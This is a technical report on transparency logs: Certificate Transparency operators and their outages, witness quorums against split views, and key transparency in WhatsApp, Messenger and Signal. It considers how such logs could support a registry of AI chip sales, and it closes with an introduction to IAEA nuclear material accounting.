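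Sunlight, a program the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda wrote with support from Let's Encrypt, gathers new certificates for about a second, adds them to the tree, stores the signed tree head and only then returns the SCTs. Let's Encrypt tested it for a year on all its certificates, which make up more than half of those that browsers trust. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, reported that one server per log could comfortably handle the incoming certificates.

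Sunlight produces the newer, static kind of log, which consists of plain files called tiles. Each tile holds 256 entries, or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. A full tile never changes, so any web server can deliver it and anyone can keep a copy. Older logs compute each answer from a database, and at Let's Encrypt the database for six months' certificates had reached 7 to 10 terabytes. One of Let's Encrypt's test logs failed when its database reached the software's size limit.

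The static specification allows an operator to promise inclusion before publishing an entry. DeBlasio acknowledged in March 2025 that an SCT could merely state the position where the entry will go. Chrome allows up to a minute for publication. TesseraCT, Google's program for static logs, has a setting that makes it wait for publication before issuing an SCT, and Ayer advises operators not to turn it off. Google's next design for certificates would close the gap because, according to Google (2026), an authority could not issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree.

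### What a log costs to run

*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs at nearly seven figures a year. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting certificates into them at the end of November 2025 and now runs only static logs. Valsorda's firm, Geomys, runs a static log called Tuscolo. *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (Valsorda, 2025) put its cost at £7,760 ($10,350) a year, including hardware, hosting and support. Tuscolo returns 99 per cent of its SCTs within 1.04 seconds. By April 2026 it was using two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory, according to *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026).

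The gap between the two bills overstates what the new design saves. MerkleMap, a monitoring service that refuses to support static logs, argues in *Static Certificate Transparency* that databases for logs of Let's Encrypt's size should cost at most $100,000 to $200,000 a year in Amazon's cloud, and less than $20,000 on dedicated machines. If that is right, much of Tuscolo's advantage comes from owning a server. Aas says that the database is the largest cost and that serving more readers takes large database machines with fast disks and plenty of memory, but does not break the bill down. Either way, cost is not a major obstacle for a chip registry, because Tuscolo is built to handle billions of entries and a chip log would need perhaps tens of millions.

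Making sure that staff respond to warnings is harder. In March 2025 several of DigiCert's logs broke down when new certificates arrived at two to two and a half times the earlier rate. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) reports that the disks behind the Nessie 2025 log could handle half the operations per second that the load required. Google had reported missed deadlines on 17 March, and DigiCert's own alarms went off repeatedly from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. By then certificates were missing from Nessie 2025, and Google retired it. DigiCert blamed the delay on alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

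### Failures that several logs share

At least three of the 23 failures Ayer lists affected more than one log. In September 2022, DigiCert lost several of its Yeti logs at once to database failures, as DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*. In 2023, three logs were down for weeks because their databases were so slow to recover.

DigiCert ran its Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 logs on the same program, which it had tested only up to a billion entries. Yeti held 1.25 billion when DigiCert warned that it might eventually fail in a similar way to Nessie. Google retired Yeti in July 2025 after errors in the log. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) reports that these errors could not be undone.

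DigiCert's other two logs, Wyvern and Sphinx, ran on Trillian, a different program written at Google, with a different database. Both still collapsed in the same month as Nessie, and the two had the same connection errors. They shared a surge of submissions and a support team that did not know the software well. Running two programs therefore gives limited protection if one organisation looks after both. When independent organisations run the same program, a fault in it can affect them all. A registry shared between governments could easily have this weakness if they all adopted one supplier's software.

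The newer logs also run on few different programs. In *Static CT Logs*, Suvorov (2026) asked in March whether any accepted static log used something other than Sunlight or TesseraCT. The only alternative named was Cloudflare's own program, and Google had set aside Cloudflare's static logs because of availability problems that Cloudflare had yet to explain.

### Which operators the authorities actually use

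*Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reported in September 2025 that most of the world's certificates went into logs run by five operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. Chrome's list looks reasonably diverse by comparison. In *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, published a month later, Acer (2025) thanked those five along with Geomys, IPng Networks and TrustAsia.

A log's size is a poor measure of how much anyone relies on it, because people copy certificates from one log to another. The SCTs inside new certificates are a better measure. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) counted these each day and in April showed the following pattern among large certificate authorities.

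| Certificate authority | Logs whose SCTs it mainly used, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | All accepted logs, fairly evenly, with a preference for static ones since 27 March |
| Google Trust Services | A mix of older logs |
| Sectigo | Google, Sectigo |
| GoDaddy | Google, DigiCert, Cloudflare |
| DigiCert | Google, DigiCert |

Certificates are spread across log operators more widely than it looks, because Let's Encrypt issues so many of them, but the spread is narrow when counted by authority. Sectigo and DigiCert each relied on their own logs and Google's, so either could have hidden a certificate with only Google's help.

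Habit explains much of this. Rob Stradling of Sectigo said the company had always used a fixed list of logs, set by hand, and typically changed it only when a log was down or struggling. Freddy Zhang of Google Trust Services said its submission software still followed the requirement to use one Google log, a rule Google had dropped four years earlier. Both companies were working on replacements. Apple also still required one SCT from a log of the older design, and fewer organisations ran those after Let's Encrypt stopped. The rules for a chip log could require firms to submit entries to several operators, but the firms would probably settle on whichever two were easiest to reach.

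### Honest errors that look like tampering

Some of the accidents in Ayer's count produced the same evidence as fraud. In 2016 an operator reused a live log's key for a test log, so one key had signed two incompatible histories. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to a live log's storage, with similar results for two logs. Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 log gave out a few entries dated days or weeks later than their neighbours. *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) traces these dates to a database migration the previous December. In a chip registry, dating a sale two weeks late could change whether it appears to comply with an export rule.

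Restoring a backup, the usual way to recover a failed database, can also damage a log. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, warns that backups are useless for a log because restoring one rolls back its state. The log would be missing entries the operator had already promised to keep, and once the operator added new ones in their place, its next tree heads would contradict the old ones. Cloudflare points out that an operator also cannot simply roll back a software update that has made the log's output wrong.

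After more than a decade, specialists still disagree about what proves a violation. In a mailing list discussion in May 2026, Ayer (2026) argued in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that the dates on a log's entries can be conclusive evidence that the operator missed its deadline. Philippe Boneff replied that the dates and positions of the entries raised a suspicion, and that not all logs make their promises in the same order. A similar dispute between two governments that each suspect the other of hiding chips could end the agreement.

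Browser makers can keep such disputes small because they have written procedures for them. At Google, an on-call engineer first checks whether Google's own monitoring is at fault, then contacts the operator and moves the discussion to a public list. Before removing a log, the team works out which certificates would be affected. Penalties also vary in severity. A log that is at risk can become read-only, which means it accepts no new entries but its existing SCTs remain fully valid. In October 2025 Google also published how it judges the severity of incidents, and DeBlasio (2025) said in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* that Google would enforce the new text only for future cases.

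A chip registry would need equivalent rules before its first entry, including how long an operator has to explain a mismatch, who may close a log, and whether receipts from a closed log still count. It would also need rules for corrections, which certificate logs can do without because an authority revokes a wrong certificate and issues another. Chip records will contain mistyped serial numbers and misnamed buyers, and the remedy is a new entry that corrects the old one. Without limits on corrections, a seller could replace an awkward buyer's name the day after an inspector asks about it. The log would preserve both versions and their order, but the registry would still need rules on what evidence a correction requires and whether the buyer must sign it.

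Closing a log would also be more disruptive for a chip registry than for a certificate log. Certificates expire within months, so a retired log soon stops mattering. Chips stay in use for years, so a new log would have to take over the old one's entries, and readers would need to check the copy against the last sound tree head. In Yeti 2022, anyone who had saved a tree head that DigiCert signed before the faulty entry could still use it to check the log's record of more than 65 million certificates.

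## Witnesses that stop a log showing different records to different readers

A saved tree head protects a reader against later changes to the history the operator showed them, but not against the operator showing other readers a different history all along.

Suppose the operator of the toy chip log shows the export regulator the copy with the backdated entry 3 and shows the cloud firm the true copy. The firm is the reader most likely to notice a false date, because it knows when it bought the chip. Both readers run every check.

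| Step | Cloud firm | Export regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint entry 3 | 637 | 751 |
| Combine with 290 | 941 | 283 |
| Combine 531 with the result | 180 | 574 |
| Combine with 872 | 644 | 826 |
| Signed tree head for eight entries | 644 | 826 |
| Combine that head with 476, for entry 9 | 264 | 810 |
| Signed tree head for nine entries | 264 | 810 |

Every result matches, and the operator sent both readers the same four hashes. Each proof links a reader's tree head only to entries and earlier heads from the same copy of the log, so no proof links the regulator's head to the firm's.

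The operator can never merge the two copies, because no later tree head can extend both 264 and 810. It has to maintain both for as long as the log runs and keep the two readers from comparing what they have seen.

### Readers who compare tree heads

The simplest remedy is gossip, in which readers exchange the tree heads they have seen. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft internet standard, proposed three ways for web browsers to do this. A browser could keep the SCTs it receives from a website and return them on a later visit, so that the site could pass them to auditors. This works only if anyone intercepting the connection eventually stops. Browsers could also leave tree heads at websites for other visitors to collect, or report directly to an auditor the user trusts.

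Most of the draft's complications come from privacy. An SCT reveals which site a user visited, so a browser can safely return it only to that site. A tree head doesn't identify a site, but it can be used to track people if only a few of them hold it. The draft therefore let browsers pass on only recent tree heads, and none from logs that sign new ones too often. The draft expired in July 2018, and gossip among browsers never got much beyond the proposal.

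Gossip does work on a smaller scale among users of Go, a programming language from Google. Go programs reuse modules, which are packages of code that other people publish. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) describes a checksum database in which Google logs a hash of each module version. Go's download tool checks an inclusion proof for every module, which is stricter than a browser's practice of accepting a log's promise to include a certificate. The remaining danger is that Google, or an intruder, could show one company a log containing a doctored module's hash and everyone else a clean log.

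Ayer has run an independent auditor for this database since 2020. According to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, a programmer can use one command to upload the latest tree head on their machine and learn whether it agrees with the auditor's. In February 2026 the database held about 50 million records, and the auditor listed no conflicting tree heads. That is mild reassurance, since the auditor can compare only the tree heads it receives. It would detect a split view aimed at one company only if somebody there ran the command.

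Gossip also needs a channel that the attacker does not control. *Follow up from weekly meet* (Dahlberg, 2026) gives the example of the iPhone that the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock in 2016. The phone was isolated, so it could not have compared its view of the log with anyone else's. An inspector in a foreign data centre would be in a similar position if their only connection belonged to the host.

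### Chrome's spot checks

Google's sampling of SCTs through Chrome is a more limited check, which DeBlasio described in a discussion started by Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* With default settings, Chrome picks a small proportion of connections and asks Google about one SCT from each, in a way meant to hide which one. If the certificate should be in Google's copy of the logs but isn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name. This can expose a split view, because a certificate that a log operator showed only to its victim would be missing from Google's copy. Chrome doesn't run this check for users who have turned off Google's protection against dangerous sites.

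Chrome checks one connection in 10,000. When Lehmkuhl (2024) asked about this rate in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, the Chrome engineer Chris Thompson said it had worked well enough to find SCTs without log entries, most recently at the log Sabre 2025h1. But Thompson expected most users to make few or no checks, and with default settings a copy of Chrome can never send more than three reports. If a user met a false certificate on a hundred connections, the chance that Chrome checked any of them would be at most 1 per cent.

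DeBlasio conceded in the same exchange that the checks catch accidents but are not effective against a targeted attack. Raising the rate is awkward because the privacy protection is weaker than Google had thought. Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out that people mostly visit popular sites, so Google could narrow many lookups to about two candidates.

A regulator could check every receipt from a chip registry against its own copy of the log, provided buyers handed the receipts over. This would be more practical than on the web, because a registry would have far fewer sales than the web has connections and a regulator is usually entitled to know the buyer.

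### What a witness checks

Before a tree head reaches the reader, a witness checks it against the last head it signed. Suppose a witness has signed the head 644 for eight entries. It needs to store only that head. When entry 9 arrives, the operator sends the new head, 264, with the consistency proof, 476. The witness checks the proof, signs the new head with the time and stores it in place of the old one. If the operator then asks it to sign 810 for the same nine entries, the witness refuses because 810 conflicts with the head it has just signed. A regulator whose software requires the witness's signature will reject 810.

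The specification *tlog witness* also requires the operator to start its proof from the last tree head that the witness signed. Otherwise, the witness rejects the request. Consistency proofs are short, so checking them takes little work. Valsorda notes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that this makes witnesses cheap enough to run free as a public service.

The companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines a witness's signature as a statement that, at the given time, this was the largest consistent tree head the witness had seen for that log. The witness cannot know what the operator has shown to others. A new witness also has no earlier head to compare the first one with, so it would sign whichever head it received.

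Witnesses don't read the entries either. The operator could backdate entry 3 before any witness signed, and the signatures would still be valid. But because of the witnesses, the operator would have to show the false date to everyone, including the cloud firm, which could recognise that it was false.

The signature also needs a time, because without one the operator could keep giving a monitor last month's tree head, which is genuine but leaves out the newest entries. Even specialists can forget to check the time. Valsorda's demonstration service first appeared without this check, as Valsorda later pointed out.

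### How many witnesses are enough

A reader who relies on one witness has to trust that witness instead of the operator. Readers therefore usually choose *n* witnesses and accept a tree head only if at least *t* of them have signed it.

Suppose an operator wants two readers with the same list of *n* witnesses to accept conflicting heads. Each head needs at least *t* signatures, so the two together need at least 2*t*. At least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must therefore sign both heads, which an honest witness never does. A split view thus requires at least 2*t* − *n* dishonest witnesses, and that number is enough if the operator can divide the honest witnesses evenly between the two histories.

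Witnesses can also halt a log by refusing to sign its tree heads. If readers require signatures from *t* of *n* witnesses and *n* − *t* + 1 refuse, only *t* − 1 are left to sign, so readers accept no new tree heads.

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals that halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
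| 10 | 10 | 1 |

With ten witnesses, requiring five signatures doesn't prevent a split view, because the operator can show one history to five honest witnesses and a different one to the other five. Requiring seven balances the risk of a split view against the risk of a halt, because each takes four witnesses. Four colluders can sign both heads while the six honest witnesses divide three and three, and four refusals leave only six signatures. Any three witnesses can therefore misbehave in any way without splitting or stopping the log. If countries divided the witnesses among themselves, any bloc with four could do either.

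The calculation counts careless witnesses as dishonest. For example, a witness that restores its records from an old backup may no longer have a head it signed, and may then unknowingly sign a conflicting one.

Readers can use different thresholds. In Valsorda's example, ordinary users require signatures from three of ten witnesses, so that they can carry on when most witnesses are offline. Monitors must then see heads signed by eight, so that at least one witness has signed for both groups (3 + 8 − 10 = 1). If only one has, that witness must be honest. If users and monitors relied on entirely separate witnesses, the operator could show each group a different history without any witness colluding.

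Who runs the witnesses matters as much as how many there are. Valsorda's demonstration service, which looks up people's encryption keys, requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google, the Swedish privacy company Mullvad, and Geomys. With that threshold, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view, and Geomys also runs the log. In principle, it could show one history to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, and sign both itself. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but a chip registry should not count a witness that belongs to the log's operator.

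### Who witnesses the software logs

Sigsum, a project for logging signatures on software, included witnesses in its design from the start. The user's software checks an inclusion proof and the witness signatures on the tree head, and can do so offline. *Named policies for Sigsum*, from the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik, describes the project's first ready-made list of logs and witnesses for production use, which dates from 2025. Three separate companies, Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis, each run one of the list's witnesses, and the first two also each run a log. Glasklar Teknik acknowledges a weakness in this choice and plans new lists as more witnesses become available.

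Sigstore, a widely used open-source project for signing software, runs a log called Rekor that records who signed what. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesign that stores the log as tiles. The new version publishes a tree head about every two seconds, and Sigstore planned to add witness signatures later, which would add some further delay. Sigstore has since decided to keep the first version as the default for its public service for the foreseeable future. Both the new version and the coming replacement of signature algorithms require changes to users' software, and the project would rather disrupt users only once.

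Outsiders have added witnesses to logs that launched without them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes OmniWitness, a program from Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains much of the software for such logs. Volunteers used it to watch the Go checksum database, Sigsum, Sigstore and several other logs. Keeping all the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date was difficult, so the team built ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device, and placed 15 with custodians around the world.

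The fifteen devices do not count as fifteen witnesses in the formula because they all depend on TrustFabric, as Transparency.dev acknowledges. Custodians hold the hardware, and the team logs every update to the devices' software, which would make a secret change difficult. A flaw in the shared design would still affect every device.

The newest effort, the Witness Network, keeps public lists of logs, and witnesses that follow a list automatically begin to serve each log added to it. Most of the witnesses are still at the trial stage. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed a development witness and a staging (near-final test) witness from Google, and said the production witness was still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness will probably run into bugs and that no alarm calls staff when it fails. IPng Networks offers a staging witness and a testing witness,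 and promises to support the testing one until December 2029. A chip registry starting now could use this software but would probably have to recruit its own witnesses.

Signatures and proofs protect only readers whose software checks them properly. OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (August 2026) disclosed a flaw in Go's tool for downloading modules. A malicious download server could forge up to two of the log's tiles, and the tool would accept an altered module. Nobody could have detected this by examining the log, because the log itself was intact. The Go developers fixed the flaw by making the tool check every tile against the hashes above it.

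### If a signature scheme fails

Operators and witnesses both rely on digital signatures, and a chip registry may well outlive its first signature scheme. The usual worry is that a large quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones. A second concern is that someone may find a flaw in the mathematics of a scheme. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had discovered such flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the statement is not evidence that the schemes used in logs are weak. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

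If somebody could forge the signatures on a chip log, they could sign head 826 in an honest operator's name and make that operator appear to have cheated. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* points out that readers could not tell the forged head from a real one. A dishonest operator could also dismiss any genuine conflicting head as a forgery. Forged witness signatures would make the quorum worthless, whatever the values of *n* and *t*.

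The hash tree would still be secure. A regulator that wrote down 644 before the break could still check the first eight entries against it, because finding a different list with the same root would require defeating the hash function. According to Transparency.dev, a quantum computer would reduce a 256-bit hash to about the strength of a 128-bit one, which is still impractically hard to attack. But a regulator that first received 644 after the break could not be sure that the operator had signed it.

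An append-only log can move its old records to a new signature scheme with little work if it does so before the old signatures can be forged. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) examines three ways of moving records to new signatures: signing new records under both schemes, signing each old record again, and putting a batch of old records under one Merkle root. An append-only log already has such a root, so the operator and witnesses need only sign the current tree head with the new scheme to cover every earlier entry. Buyers should also fetch inclusion proofs to that head, because receipts signed under the old scheme will prove nothing once anyone can forge them.

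The *tlog checkpoint* format for tree heads allows such a change because readers' software must ignore signatures it does not recognise. An operator can therefore add a new signature beside the old one and let readers update gradually. *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (OpenSSF Community Day, 2026) proposes this for Rekor, with a conventional signature and one in ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard. The second signature protects readers only once their software requires it. Sigsum originally allowed only one signature scheme and one hash function, because a choice of algorithms makes software more complicated and less secure. Under that design, replacing either one means changing the protocol for everybody.

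Google's staging witnesses already return ML-DSA signatures, and *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends them for new deployments. Each signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with today's 64. A tree head signed by its operator and seven witnesses would therefore carry about 19 kilobytes of signatures, up from half a kilobyte. An inspector looking up a chip could easily download that, but it is too much for a browser to receive on every connection.

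Web engineers are working on Merkle Tree Certificates, in which a certificate authority logs its certificates in its own tree and signs only the root of each batch. Independent cosigners act as witnesses by checking that the tree only grows. Browsers receive the important tree heads in advance, so a website has to send only its certificate details and a few hashes.

A broken hash function would do more damage than a broken signature scheme. With a broken hash function, an operator could replace an old entry with a false one that has the same hash, and the tree head in the regulator's files would match both. To prevent this, the registry would have to build a new tree over all its entries with a stronger function, and have the witnesses sign its root, before the old function was broken.

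## Messaging-key logs that prove their history without publishing their entries

A witness can confirm, without reading a log's entries, that the log only grows, so an operator could hide the entries and still have witnesses. Certificate logs don't need this, because certificates are public anyway and site owners must read the logs to find false ones. But a public log of chip sales would show a company's competitors how many chips it had bought and from whom, and would show foreign governments where a country keeps its computing power.

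Messaging services faced a milder form of the problem because they could not publish their users' phone numbers. Several now use a technique called key transparency, in which they run logs whose entries outsiders cannot read.

### How a messaging service could hand out a false key

Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message. When Bob writes to Alice, his app encrypts the message with Alice's public key, which it fetches from the service's server. Someone who controls that server could supply their own key instead, read Bob's message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and send it on.

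Two users can detect the swap by comparing a number on their phones. WhatsApp (2023) described a 60-digit number that users must compare again whenever either of them reinstalls the app. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*, almost nobody made such comparisons.

A log like those used for certificates would expose a false key, but it would also publish everyone's number, and Alice would have to download all of it to find the entries about her. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes a directory that avoids both problems. The directory is a Merkle tree in which each user's name determines one fixed place, so the server can send Alice a short proof about only her entry. It can also prove that a name has no entry by showing that its place is empty. Alice's app checks her entry in the background, and Bob's app accepts her key only with a proof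 that it is in the tree. To deceive Bob, the server would have to put the false key in the tree, where Alice's app would find it, or show Bob a different tree from the one it shows Alice (a split view).

### Hiding the names and the contents

Every proof contains hashes of neighbouring branches, so it reveals which nearby places in the tree have entries. If the server computed each user's place just by hashing the user's name, an outsider could hash millions of likely names and see which ones fall in those places. This would be easy with phone numbers. It would also be feasible with chip identifiers, which follow a regular pattern, and the same weakness affects any list of identifiers that a chipmaker commits to.

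A verifiable random function (VRF) prevents such guessing. It turns each name into a fixed, random-looking number that only the holder of a secret key, here the server, can compute. The server can also prove that the number is correct, and anyone can check the proof with the matching public key. Outsiders therefore have to ask the server about each name, and the server can refuse or limit their requests. The server cannot enter Alice in two places, because only one would pass the check. CONIKS used a close relative of the VRF. WhatsApp applies a VRF to the user's phone number, the version number of the key and a flag for whether the key is current. Someone who stole the secret key could test guesses about who is in the log but could not rewrite its history.

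The server also hides the contents of each entry by storing a commitment, which is a hash of the entry together with a random number that the server keeps secret. A plain hash would let outsiders test guesses about the entry. Entry 3 of the toy chip log, for example, records the sale of chip A-017 to the cloud firm on 20 March and has the fingerprint 637. A rival that suspected the sale could fingerprint it with each date in March and would get 637 on the twentieth attempt. With the toy rule and the random number 258, the commitment is 3 × 637 + 7 × 258 = 3,717, which the rule shortens to 717. The rival sees only 717 and cannot test its guesses without the random number. The server opens the commitment for a reader entitled to the entry by sending the entry and the number 258, and the reader recomputes 717 from them.

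A commitment should also stop the server from changing its account later. The toy rule is again too weak, because the backdated sale, with fingerprint 751, also gives 717 if the server claims the random number was 352. A real hash function would prevent this.

### Checking that the directory only grows

A CONIKS server signs a new root every epoch, a period of perhaps an hour, and each signed root includes the hash of the previous one. Auditors check only that these roots form one unbroken chain, which takes about 2.5 kB of data a day for each service. This makes a split view hard to sustain, but the server can still replace entries, so a false key could be in the tree for one epoch and then be removed. A user's app therefore has to check the user's key in every epoch, including those it missed while offline.

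Later designs close this gap. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) keeps every version of a key in its directory, and *Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023) reduces the storage this needs. When Alice gets a new phone, the server keeps the entry for version 1 of her key, adds one for version 2, and adds another that marks version 1 as stale. For each epoch, it also produces a proof that the new tree contains everything in the old one. As long as at least one honest auditor checks each of these proofs, Alice can return after a month offline, ask for her key's history and detect any version she didn't create.

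Meta (2023), WhatsApp's owner, announced a directory of this kind in April 2023. Every five minutes, the server added the latest keys and put the audit proof in public storage that blocks deletion for five years. That August, the app still could not request a user's key history, so Alice would have missed a false key that the server had already replaced. It also relied on WhatsApp's own signature to guard against split views. The signature stops an impostor but does not stop WhatsApp from signing two different roots.

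Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's directory since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer describe two checks in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Cloudflare signs only one root for each epoch, in numerical order. It also recomputes the change from the old tree to the new one to confirm that nothing has disappeared, but does this later because the calculation is heavy. Anyone can repeat the audit with the program described in Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*.

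The technique has since spread. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced a second directory, which Cloudflare also audits. It publishes an epoch about every two minutes, with hundreds of thousands of new keys in each, and already holds billions of entries. Signal followed on 11 August 2026, as Yen announced in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (2026). Its outside auditors are Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. The common standard is unfinished, and McMillion and Linker were still revising their draft, *Key Transparency Protocol*, in November 2026.

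Signal's app requires signatures from three auditors, because Signal runs one itself. By the formula for witnesses, all three would have to cheat for the app to keep accepting a split view, while any one of them could halt the automatic check by not signing. Users would then have to compare numbers by hand again. The app accepts signatures up to seven days old, so a malicious server could maintain a split view for a week before warnings appear, as Trail of Bits (2026) concedes. Trail of Bits, which is unpaid, wrote its auditing program from scratch, and this reduces the risk that one bug misleads several auditors.

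Relying on so few auditors is a weakness, especially as Cloudflare serves all three apps. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi blame the small number of auditors on a shortage of expertise, the number of competing designs and the computing needed at this scale. In one incident, WhatsApp's log stopped publishing epochs, and the backlog made the proofs six times larger, more than Cloudflare had provided for. In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) worry that somebody could pressure or compromise the auditors. They propose that apps add 119 bytes about the log's state to some ordinary messages, so that users' phones can compare what they have seen. In their simulation of 12,000 users, with a fifth taking part, this exposed a split view in about five minutes. Chip sellers could do something similar by printing the latest tree head on their invoices.

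### What outsiders still learn

According to *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), an auditor of a log with hidden entries still learns the total number of changes, their order and roughly when each happened. The auditor cannot see names or keys, and cannot tell a new user from an existing user with a new key. People who look up an entry also learn when the server added it and how large the directory is.

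The growth of a messaging-key log with billions of users shows little about any one of them. A chip log would have far fewer entries, and its growth might reveal a chipmaker's shipments before the company reported them to investors. A burst of entries just after a government approved an export could point to the buyer.

The standard way to hide a log's real growth rate is padding, in which the operator adds fake entries that an auditor cannot tell from real ones, so that the log seems to grow steadily. But padding makes it harder to check the log's completeness against factory output, because an inspector could count the real chips only if the operator opened every entry for them, including the fakes.

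Malvai and colleagues define privacy as protection from everyone except the service itself, so the operator still sees every entry. That is acceptable for WhatsApp, which needs its users' phone numbers to deliver messages. But the operator of an international chip log would have a full list of who holds which chips, and hiding the entries from other readers would not reassure a government that distrusts the operator.

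### A chip log with hidden entries

In the toy log, chip A-017 goes to the distributor, then the cloud firm, then the reseller, so its record has three versions. When the chip reaches the reseller, the operator adds version 3 and marks version 2 as stale. A customs officer who wants to know the current holder receives the opened entry for version 3, a proof that it is in the tree, and proofs that the tree contains neither a stale marker for version 3 nor a version 4. A certificate-style inclusion proof alone could not show that version 3 is current.

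The cloud firm's own check is harder than Alice's, because Alice knows the one phone number to ask about. The cloud firm can look up the chips it has handled, but if the log falsely names it as the buyer of chip A-021, it has no reason to ask about that chip. The operator should therefore also file each entry under the names of the seller and the buyer, numbering each company's items in order. The cloud firm has four entries (3, 4, 7 and 8), so it looks up its items 1 to 4 and asks for proof that item 5 does not exist. Auditors cannot see whether the list by chip agrees with the list by company, so anyone who opens a chip's entry should also ask for the matching item in the buyer's list and proof that no earlier number is missing.

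Regulators could have numbered lists too. If each country's regulator is entitled to see the sales made there, the toy log's readers would divide as follows.

| Reader | What it receives | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Entries 3, 4, 7 and 8, opened, and proof that it has no fifth | Whether the log attributes the right deals to it |
| Singapore's regulator | Entries 3, 6 and 7, opened, and proof that it has no fourth | Whether the sales match licences, customs files and inspections |
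| Auditors | Concealed places and commitments, and a proof for each epoch | Whether anything has disappeared |
| Everyone | Signed tree heads | Whether they all have the same one |

Such checks would use little bandwidth. By Melara and colleagues' formula, a lookup in a log of ten million entries takes about a kilobyte, so a firm with 100,000 chips could check them all by downloading about 100 megabytes. Messenger probably adds ten million keys within two hours, so auditing a whole chip log would take much less work than auditing Messenger's, and every participating government could do it for itself.

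Commitments also allow a kind of deletion. McMillion notes that, to comply with privacy law, a service can destroy the data and the secret number behind a commitment, after which nobody can recover the entry, although the tree still verifies. A dishonest chip-log operator could use the same method to make a sale it wanted to hide unreadable. Buyers, sellers and regulators would then need their own copies of the data and secret number to prove what the entry had contained.

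### Fewer people to notice a false entry

People without access to the entries cannot search this kind of log for oddities the way Ayer did with Symantec's certificates and Google did after the September 2026 hijackings. Auditors cannot do it for them. Yen acknowledges that auditors would approve a false key for Alice as long as the server added it correctly.

The people named in the entries therefore have to detect any problems. This works fairly well in messaging because users want their own keys to be right. But in a compute registry, a smuggler's front company would not report its own entry, which might be accurate but incomplete, and neither would a seller involved in the scheme. Signal's check has a similar limit. According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, it does not verify anyone's real-world identity.

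Even an honest owner may be unable to prove that an entry is false. Because people lose their phones, services let them replace a key after only a password or similar check, so an outsider can't tell whether Alice asked for the change. CONIKS offered a strict setting in which the old key must sign for the new one, but anyone who loses the old key then loses the name. Companies are better than individuals at looking after keys, so a chip log could reasonably adopt the strict setting. If seller and buyer both had to sign each sale, an operator could not invent one on its own.

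Almost no one but regulators could notice a collusive sale, and each regulator would see only part of the log. A company that buys small lots in Singapore, Dublin and Toronto through three subsidiaries might look unremarkable to all three regulators. An operator could restore some outside scrutiny by publishing every entry after, say, two years, and journalists could check the entries against tree heads saved when the sales were logged. The chips would have been running for two years by then, but the names and addresses might lead investigators to companies that were still buying.

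## How nuclear material is accounted for

A log cannot show whether a chip is at its recorded location, so someone has to check in person. Inspectors from the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have the longest practice at comparing records with dangerous objects. They check that uranium and plutonium from civil nuclear industries do not go into weapons, under a system called safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

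In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined the record of these inspections to judge whether states could verify a treaty on AI. Baker, who did the work mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic. Inspectors follow uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Similarly, would-be regulators of AI want to follow chips because data and algorithms are harder to track.

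### From the plant's ledger to Vienna

Accounting for nuclear material starts with the operators of reactors, fuel factories and other plants, who divide their sites into material balance areas, zones where they can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), imports, deliveries from other areas and plutonium newly made in a reactor increase an area's balance. Shipments, measured waste, radioactive decay, accidents and theft reduce it.

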